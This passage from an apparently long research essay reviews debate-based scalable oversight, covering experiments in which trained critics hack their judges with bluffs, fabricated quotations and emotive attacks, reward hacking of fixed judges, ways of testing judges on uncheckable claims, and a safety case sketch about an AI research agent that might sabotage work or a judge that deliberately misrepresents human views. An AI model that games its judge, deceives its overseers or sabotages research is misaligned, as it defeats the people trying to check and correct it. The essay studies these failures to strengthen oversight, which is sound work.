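Rewards also overrode bad instructions. The researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, and at first she did. After training, she solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

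After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that he may lie, as long as Alice's answers improve. That is reasonable if the goal is a model that answers questions. In factuality assessment, however, the goal is a verdict, and people may read the debate to understand it, so a critic that lies does harm even if the generator improves.

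### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Hacking happened faster with this judge. Its verdicts stayed most correlated with the truth when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less so with the critique alone, and least with no critic. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the ordinary judge with one critique. The reply made no difference under the ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already stable with one critique.

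This is some evidence that debate can make up for a judge's weakness, which is the main hope behind scalable oversight. The transcripts are less reassuring, because with only one critique, Bob mostly bluffed and often made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the weak judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she became more accusatory too, although the judge went back to discussing the mathematics. In a debate about sources, quotation-checking software like that in the NYU experiments would catch some of these bluffs.

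### When critics hack the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that answers improved while the judge got worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model, on MATH, an older set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the debate had a single critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic.

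In both versions the solutions became more accurate, and their final accuracy was between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. These results come from one run of each setting.

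Answers can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose half the solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, but later accepts only 20% and 5%. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 57.5%, but right solutions still receive 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. A hack by the generator does more damage, because once the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as right ones, the average rewards are equal and training no longer favours right solutions.

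A judge that is much too harsh may therefore be tolerable for training a model to solve problems, but it would be nearly useless for assessing factual claims because it would call most true claims false.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the difference from their own results partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge solutions to them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On Brown-Cohen and Kenton's problems, the model could still improve as both a solver and a critic. A critic also has more incentive to invent errors when there are few real ones to find. Critique length probably also contributed, since 768 tokens is several times the DeepMind limit.

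### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to test a debate protocol before they train on it. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a substitute that takes less compute. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The judge scored the debates, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew several candidates from its pool and used the one that scored best.

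Without selection, each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being used. If Alice draws ten with replacement and keeps the best, the top-scoring solution has a chance of

1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 18%

and with 20 draws the chance is 33%. The model's weights don't change, but more draws put more pressure on the judge.

The tasks were 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong more often than right. When the researchers selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the solver more time to think instead helped less than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but more on the proofs.

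Selecting the critiques that hurt Alice most made almost no difference on average. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

On half of the ten main programming problems, stronger critics did help, mostly because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. One of the published examples is odd, though. The program had to calculate how many steps, on average, a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree. In the critic's test case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The first step reaches one end and the second returns to the middle. From there the expected number of further steps, R, satisfies

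R = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + R)

so R is 3 and the total is 5. The program's formula gives 6, so it is wrong. A weak critique calculated 6 and concluded that the formula matched. The strong critique, which reduced the judge's estimate that the program was correct to zero, calculated 4. The judge reached the right verdict on the strength of a wrong number, and a critic trained on that reward would learn that a confident number is enough.

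The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Brown-Cohen and Kenton | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
| Main debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Pressure on the judge | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best of up to 20 solutions |
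| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of a critic | Higher, more stable accuracy | Higher accuracy, worse verdicts | Less judge hacking on code and proofs |

The Arcadia and DeepMind results conflict on whether the critic has to improve. A fixed critic was enough in the Arcadia experiment, but in the DeepMind experiment it did no better than having no critic. The difference may be due to the amount of optimization pressure. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it can't find a trick that works on every question, whereas reinforcement learning can.

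DeepMind's other results suggest that such tricks exist. Training on only a fifth of the problems made a model rewarded for correct answers much worse on new problems, but only slightly reduced the reward that a model trained with the judge earned on them. Learning to score well with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough for assessing 20 candidate solutions but not for a long training run.

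### Fixed judges, retrained judges and new human verdicts

All three groups kept the judge fixed. A fixed judge doesn't need retraining, and developers can compare its verdicts over time because its standards don't change. Using a better judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions under two judges. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, and the better one 92%. The model trained under the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the other was still improving at the end of training. But the better judge also kept giving credit that the panel rejected. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. They intend their critic to do this.

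A developer could instead retrain the judge on the debaters' latest debates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that as a model changes, its answers become less like the ones its judge learned to assess. It also warns that updating the judge may not be enough, because the model and the judge could settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to see.

Researchers have tested whether judges stay accurate when debaters are trained to win, but mainly on questions whose correct answers they already know, as in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In prover-verifier games, a model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that these games also rely on known answers, because the smaller model is trained on true labels.

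Even true labels don't remove every problem. *V₁* (2026) describes training one model both to solve problems and to check solutions. If the model is rewarded for spotting wrong solutions, it can drift towards giving empty answers because they are easy to reject. Similarly, a debate system that shared weights between judge and debaters might learn to produce debates that are easy to judge but uninformative.

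For claims without known answers, retraining needs new human verdicts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the closest equivalent for ordinary chatbot training. In each of four rounds, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, a much larger model rated the answers in place of humans, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those ratings. Reward hacking shrank from round to round, and keeping all the earlier ratings worked much better than other ways of combining the data. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little hacking remained after the fourth. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was the safest choice, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward model early often kept doing so.

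Four rounds of 1,000 human verdicts would cost about $13,200 at the COVID-19 study's rate of about $3.30 a verdict. People's systematic errors are a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a judge retrained on their verdicts would learn those errors too. This problem didn't arise in the experiment with simulated raters, whose verdicts were correct by definition.

Limiting the debaters is the only one of these remedies shown to rescue a debate training run. Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty when the solver can show that an objection was groundless, and simultaneous final speeches so that the critic doesn't get the last word. No published work has tested either suggestion. No published experiment seems to have trained debaters against a judge of factual claims while people kept correcting that judge with new verdicts.

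### What would have to hold for factual claims

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, and the judge in the DeepMind experiment had no training on debates. A trained judge might resist the tricks in its training transcripts, as the NYU judge did, but those transcripts were made before the debaters learned to win. Debaters could also learn to imitate any style the judge associates with honesty.

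For the results to carry over, the judge must be able to check the objection that decides the debate, and for factual claims that usually takes evidence from outside the debate. Training can go wrong when the judge lacks that evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examines a well-known experiment in which training on feedback seemed to teach models to mislead people. In one part, the reward model had to assess arguments about a story it couldn't read, so it had no way to reward correct answers. Critics of the experiment call this setup unrealistic, but a judge of factual claims is in much the same position whenever it can't open the sources.

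The critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right from wrong, but the DeepMind researchers found that this isn't enough. It must also be able to persuade the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. People with firm views on a disputed subject could be just as hard to persuade, and a judge trained on their verdicts might become equally resistant.

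The rewards would need to change for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In these experiments, the critic earned nothing by agreeing that a solution was right, so it learned to object to everything. If "not settled by the evidence" were a possible verdict, a critic could aim for it on almost every claim, because raising doubts is easier than proving a claim false. DeepMind's preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. A judge of factual claims needs some version of that verdict, but researchers don't yet have a reward that lets debaters reach it honestly.

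## How can the judge be tested on claims that people cannot check?

Developers need the judge most for claims whose answers they don't know. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't directly measure how well training carries over to a task unless they can evaluate performance on that task. They therefore have to rely on indirect tests, and the right test depends on why people can't check the claims.

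Some claims take a lot of work to check. A researcher could read the budgets of 400 towns to find out whether library spending fell last year, but couldn't do this for every such claim an AI system makes. Other claims need an expert, such as a cardiologist who can tell whether a trial supports a new heart drug when most people can't. There are also claims that nobody can check yet, such as that there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa.

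It isn't always obvious which claims experts can really check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. If physicists in 1880 had labelled a set of claims to test a judge, they would have marked the judge down for doubting the aether.

### Auditing a sample

Claims that are only expensive to check are the easiest case, because experts can check a random sample. Suppose a judge has given 10,000 verdicts, and experts check 300 of them at random and find 30 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

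1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The judge has therefore probably made between 660 and 1,340 mistakes. The sample has to be random, since experts who picked the claims that looked quickest to check would measure the judge's accuracy on easy claims.

The experts may also be wrong. If they mislabel 5% of true-or-false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a judge that is wrong 5.6% of the time will disagree with them 10% of the time. The audit will miss any mistakes that the experts and the judge share.

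Suppose the judge has also given verdicts on 2,000 claims that the experts couldn't check. Anywhere from none to all of these verdicts could be wrong, so even if the 10% figure is exact, the error rate for all 12,000 is somewhere between 8% and 25%. Checking 3,000 of the original claims instead of 300 would cut the audit's margin of error to about 1 point, but it would hardly narrow this range, because the sample contains none of the 2,000 claims. There is no statistical reason to expect the same error rate on them. It could easily be higher, since the judge may also go wrong without the evidence that the experts lacked.

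### Comparing non-experts with experts

When only experts can check a claim, researchers can use a test called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) from an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The AI model is "sandwiched" between people who know less than it does and experts who can still evaluate it. The non-experts use the model and an oversight method to do a task as well as they can. The experts take no part until they evaluate the result at the end.

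Volunteers with no medical training could judge 200 claims about heart drugs, first alone and then with the help of debates and a judge model's verdicts. One group of cardiologists would supply the correct labels, and a second group would judge the same claims. If the volunteers were right 55% of the time alone and 75% with help, and the second group of cardiologists was right 95% of the time, the help would have closed half the gap between the volunteers and the cardiologists. The developer should also measure the judge model's accuracy on its own. If it was right 80% of the time, the volunteers would have been right more often if they had accepted all its verdicts.

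That last comparison has been hard to win. In the first sandwiching experiment, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. But the two later studies in *Confirmation bias* found that more structured help had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. A person cannot easily improve on a model that is already very accurate.

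*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to software, where the expert's only role is to grade how well the finished document matches what the user wanted. Sandwiching is a good test of whether a judge can help people who lack expertise. But it only uses claims that experts understand, so a judge may do well because its training data contains what those experts wrote about them.

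### From easy claims to hard ones

A developer could also train a judge on claims that took fact-checkers ten minutes to check and test it on claims that took them a week. If the judge were almost as accurate on the slower claims, that would be some reason to trust it on claims slightly too hard for fact-checkers to check.

Research on other tasks gives mixed results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how difficult each question was in six sets of mathematics, science and reasoning questions. In their formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

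1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. They divided each set into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. Models trained on a distant level sometimes did worse than with no training.

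Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. This is a problem for oversight, because developers would choose the easy claims by whether people can check them. However, the results on mathematics and science questions may not be a good guide to judging. A 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which Kordi and colleagues discuss, found that reward models trained on easy problems could generalise to harder ones even when models trained to solve the problems did not. Reward models score answers, so they are more like judges than the problem-solving models are.

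Holding back whole subjects tests whether the judge's training transfers to new subjects. A developer might train the judge on claims about vaccines, climate and economics, test it on nutrition, then repeat this with each subject held back in turn. The worst result matters more than the average, because an average accuracy of 80% could include one subject at 55%.

The number of subjects limits what this test can establish, however many claims each contains. If a judge passed on ten out of ten randomly chosen subjects, the developer could be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than 26% of subjects, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. In practice, the subjects wouldn't be random, because all of them would have known answers. No one seems to have published a test of this kind for a judge trained on debates.

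### Waiting for the answer

Some claims that nobody can check today will be checkable later. A judge could read a debate about whether a drug now in a large trial prevents heart attacks, give its credence, and be scored when the trial's results come out. Repeating this for many such claims would show how well calibrated the judge is.

The developer doesn't always have to wait. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more results are available to test them on. The developer would have to limit the debaters to sources from before the cutoff so that they can't find the answer online.

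This is the only one of these tests in which nobody knew the answer when the judge's evidence was written. Its main weakness is that claims answered within a year or two may differ from claims that are never answered. A trial result also depends partly on chance, so a judge that gave a credence of 0.7 to a claim that proved false may have read the evidence correctly. The developer needs many claims to tell whether such misses came from chance or from misreading the evidence.

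No published study seems to have trained a judge on human verdicts in factual debates and then tested it on claims that people couldn't check at the time. The closest experiments use questions with known answers and make the supervisor weaker than the model it supervises.

### A weak judge as a teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the student will become better than its teacher. The weak model plays the part of people supervising a more capable system. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined this with debate in three steps:

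1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, the strong model, argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. Four copies of the weaker Qwen-7B learned to judge half of the questions from the correct answers. Each copy read different debates about the same questions.
3. The four judges labelled the other half, and a new copy of Qwen-14B trained on the average of their predictions.

The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between weak and correct supervision the student had recovered:

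(student − weak model) / (student trained on correct labels − weak model)

The table shows accuracy in percent. The weak model and the first student had no debates.

| Task | Weak model | Student, no debates | Student, with debates | Student, correct labels | Gap recovered with debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 69.2% |
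| Everyday reasoning | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 56.5% |
| Chatbot replies people preferred | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 70.0% |

The last column makes the benefit look bigger than it is. The gaps were only 2 to 4 points wide, and debates made the student 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate. On the last task every model was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so recovering 70% of that gap is little evidence of a benefit.

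Most of the gain came from using several different debates about each question. On the science questions, the student reached 91.7% with one judge reading one debate per question, 0.2 points above the student without debates. It reached 91.8% with four judges reading the same debates and 92.6% with four judges reading different debates.

A judge trained on debates supervised a stronger model, which is close to what scalable oversight requires. But the half of the questions the judge trained on and the half it labeled came from the same datasets, so it never had to label anything harder than its training questions. A better test would be to train the judge on the easy half and have it label the hard half.

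### Does the protocol favour the truth?

A judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. Suppose it simply believes whatever an adviser says. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, but nothing would stop the adviser from lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much better an AI agent does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

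log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the judge's credence in the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p(false) is its credence in the false answer when the agent argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is 0.

They tested this on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had a calculator. Their reported scores replace the logarithms with squared errors, and the formula then simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so the highest possible score is 2:

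| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

In consultancy, an agent gained very little by telling the truth. The judge was easier to mislead when it could ask questions than when it read a single argument. Debate scored best, but only slightly better than no arguments. These scores correspond to an average credence in the true answer of about 0.85 after debate and 0.81 when the judge answered alone.

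The benchmark can compare any protocols that end in a credence, but researchers must know the truth to tell the agent which side to argue. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol might do well only in subjects with known answers. They also assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie.

### What happens as the gap widens?

People can't test a judge on debaters much stronger than any that exist, but they can measure a trend among existing models and extend it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. They took each model's general ability from a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people preferred, then estimated separate ratings for judging and debating.

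Models argued opposite answers for three rounds, and other models judged the debates. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters were roughly the same as those of less capable models. On the fourth, both measures stayed mostly flat as capability increased. If the main pattern continues, it favours oversight, because judges improve and debaters don't get better at defeating them. But debaters' ratings might be flat because both sides improve together, so the result doesn't show that a judge would be safe to rely on when the dishonest debater is much stronger than the honest one.

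The researchers then estimated how well trusted models could oversee a model 400 points more capable, in several steps if that helped. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy. Debate's rate is far higher only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so oversight by debate at this gap is barely better than guessing.

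The estimate is also an extrapolation, because no two models were 400 points apart. Their general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Each question set contributed only 20 questions, and the models are from early 2025 or before. The direction of the trends is therefore more useful than the 51.7% estimate.

### What a safety case would need

Since direct testing isn't possible, a developer would have to combine indirect evidence into an argument. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch for UK AISI sets out what such an argument must establish for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The sketch's four main claims and most important supporting claims are below, with an assessment of whether a trained judge could help with each.

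| What must be true | Could a trained judge supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game about as well as possible, without holding back good arguments | No. The judge provides rewards, but other evidence must show that the debaters tried every promising strategy |
| 2. A system that plays well is nearly always right | Partly, through the claims below |
| 2a. The debate gives nearly the same answer as checking every possible argument, with no obfuscated arguments | No. This needs a proof about the protocol |
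| 2b. Checking every argument would lead to the truth | No |
| 2c. People's judgments on the final questions have few systematic errors | No. A judge trained on those judgments would learn the errors |
| 2d. The judge model reproduces people's judgments accurately | Yes. This is what training on human verdicts is for |
| 2e. Small errors in the answers don't change the conclusion | No |
| 3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues | Partly. A judge model can assess far more answers than people could |
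| 4. A small number of errors can't cause a disaster | No. This depends on where the developer uses the system |

Claim 2c is especially hard to support when people cannot check the answers. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgments with the truth in subjects such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not apply to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases, though they might miss others. A high rate of agreement is not enough to support even claim 2d, because a capable judge model could deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the debaters.

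As an example of claim 4, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them, or 10, are wrong. The developer has a large safety margin if sabotage needs 50 wrong actions, but a 1% error rate is far too high if sabotage needs only one. A single false verdict about a drug's safety could be enough for sabotage.

The sketch concludes that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case more broadly. It argues that AI researchers tend to write safety cases as justifications after development, while industries with long safety records use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

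### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that declines to answer when it is unsure can be much more reliable on the claims it does decide. Abstaining differs from a verdict of "not settled by the evidence", which is a statement about the evidence and can be wrong.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method for deciding when a judge should answer. The judge first assesses an answer to a factual question from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The researchers set both uncertainty limits using questions with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts should stay below a chosen target.

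Suppose that, before the audit, the developer had decided to accept only verdicts with at least 90% confidence. If 180 of the 300 audited verdicts qualified and 3 of those were wrong, the developer could be 95% sure that the error rate among such verdicts was below about 4.3%. But the judge's coverage, the share of claims it decides, would fall to 60%, leaving about 4,000 of the 10,000 claims undecided. People could decide these after reading debates, but they might do no better than the people in the COVID-19 study, who were wrong about 30% of the time.

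Trying many limits and keeping the one with the best coverage weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. Their method kept errors within its targets on four sets of general-knowledge questions, and searching the web let the judge answer many more of them. Without searching the web, one judge accepted about 45% of answers to trivia questions at a fairly loose target of 20% errors.

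Passing uncertain claims to people has made fact-checking of real AI answers more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human votes for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The AI was right on about 92% of the other sentences, which made up 85% of the total.

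Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so a developer would have to keep testing which kind of help was useful.

These methods depend on conditions that may not hold for uncheckable claims. Badshah and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new claims come from the same source as the ones used to set the limits, and a judge can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject. Jain and colleagues gained accuracy because people were better than the AI on the claims it passed to them. If nobody can check a claim, a person would also be guessing, so the developer may have to leave it undecided. That is safer than a wrong verdict, but the judge would be of little use if it abstained on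 most of the claims people needed it for.
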